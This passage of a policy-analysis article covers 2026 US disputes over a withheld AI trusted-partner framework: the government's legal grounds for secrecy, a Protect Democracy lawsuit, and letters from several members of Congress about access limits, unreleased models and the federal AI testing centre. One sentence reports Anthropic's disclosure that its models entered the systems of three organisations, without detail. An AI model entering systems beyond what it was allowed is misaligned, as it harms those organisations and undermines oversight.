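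| 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The government's case for withholding the framework itself looks weakest. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and in August a White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the official may have been imprecise. Privilege generally protects advice given before a decision, but the framework was a finished policy that officials had already shared with companies. The government has a better case for withholding an unsigned draft order and companies' customer lists.

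The index shows that officials were clearing trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. They drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. The lists probably came from the labs. If so, an organisation that was not already a customer would have had less chance of early access, however important its networks were.

Hickok's prediction has held so far. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds in the documents it reviewed.

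### Letters from Congress

Senate Democrats Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to senior officials on 3 August. According to MeriTalk, they argued that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" would push customers towards Chinese models, because a company can't rely on an American model that might become unavailable overnight. CyberScoop reported that they thought the administration had been too passive about the Hugging Face attack and had overstepped when it suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's models.

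They first asked about the public process and standards for deciding when to limit access to a model, according to the text published by the U.S. Senate (2026). They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Ultimately, they wanted a framework set by law. It is unclear whether the administration replied.

Two days later Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about AI models that companies had not released. His office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Banks encouraged the administration to seek more insight into developers' work before release. Biden's reporting requirement had given the government some of that information.

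On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about the testing centre, which was not the main subject of either of the other letters. Khanna (2026) asked about the centre's lack of a permanent leader and the end of its published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Asking about the findings was shrewd, since Trump's own action plan had required the centre to publish evaluations of those models.

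The Associated Press wrote that Congress had started asking about the halt, probably referring to Khanna's letter. If so, the questions came mainly from one member of the minority party, who could not compel an answer. His complaint was also narrower than the halt. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) refers to missing information on content manipulation in the centre's "latest evaluations" of Chinese models. The centre may have dropped these results before the general halt, or it may still have released some evaluations without them. It is unclear whether Lutnick replied.

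In April, a group of members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked for funding for NIST and the centre. In June, a House committee backed a bill to write the centre into law.

Democrats won control of the House in the November elections, and Zoe Lofgren announced that she would seek to chair the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST. On 12 November she told more than 30 companies, individuals and agencies to preserve their records, according to the House Science Committee Democrats (2026). It is unclear from their announcement whether the testing centre's records are included. From January 2027, a Democratic chair could back Khanna's questions with a subpoena.

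### Named critics and unnamed companies

Industry and the groups in this section both had reason to dislike the unpublished framework, so their responses can be compared fairly directly. On 4 August officials told a handful of technology firms that they would not release it. The next day, Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies left out of the meeting might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Its account of the meeting came from unnamed people familiar with it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy, while the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement.

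Protect Democracy filed its requests within three days of that meeting and sued within a month. It also put forward named declarants, including California state senator Josh Becker. The group had no model awaiting review and did not risk losing a place among the briefed companies. Smaller labs had a stronger commercial interest in seeing the terms, but they might soon need the goodwill of the officials who set them.

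OpenAI and Anthropic had asked the government to "reimagine" or "preserve" the institute. Critics outside industry were harsher. Green-Lowe wrote of "thoughtlessly crippling" the institute, and Senator Gillibrand called the administration's policy "a disaster" in a statement. TechRadar reported that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, accused Trump of being "too busy cashing in" to protect national security.

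Banks sounded much more like the companies. He recommended and encouraged, and presented his concerns as help for an administration of his own party. Firms that fear for their contracts are evidently not the only ones who make polite suggestions, but such suggestions make it hard for the public to tell that anyone disagrees.
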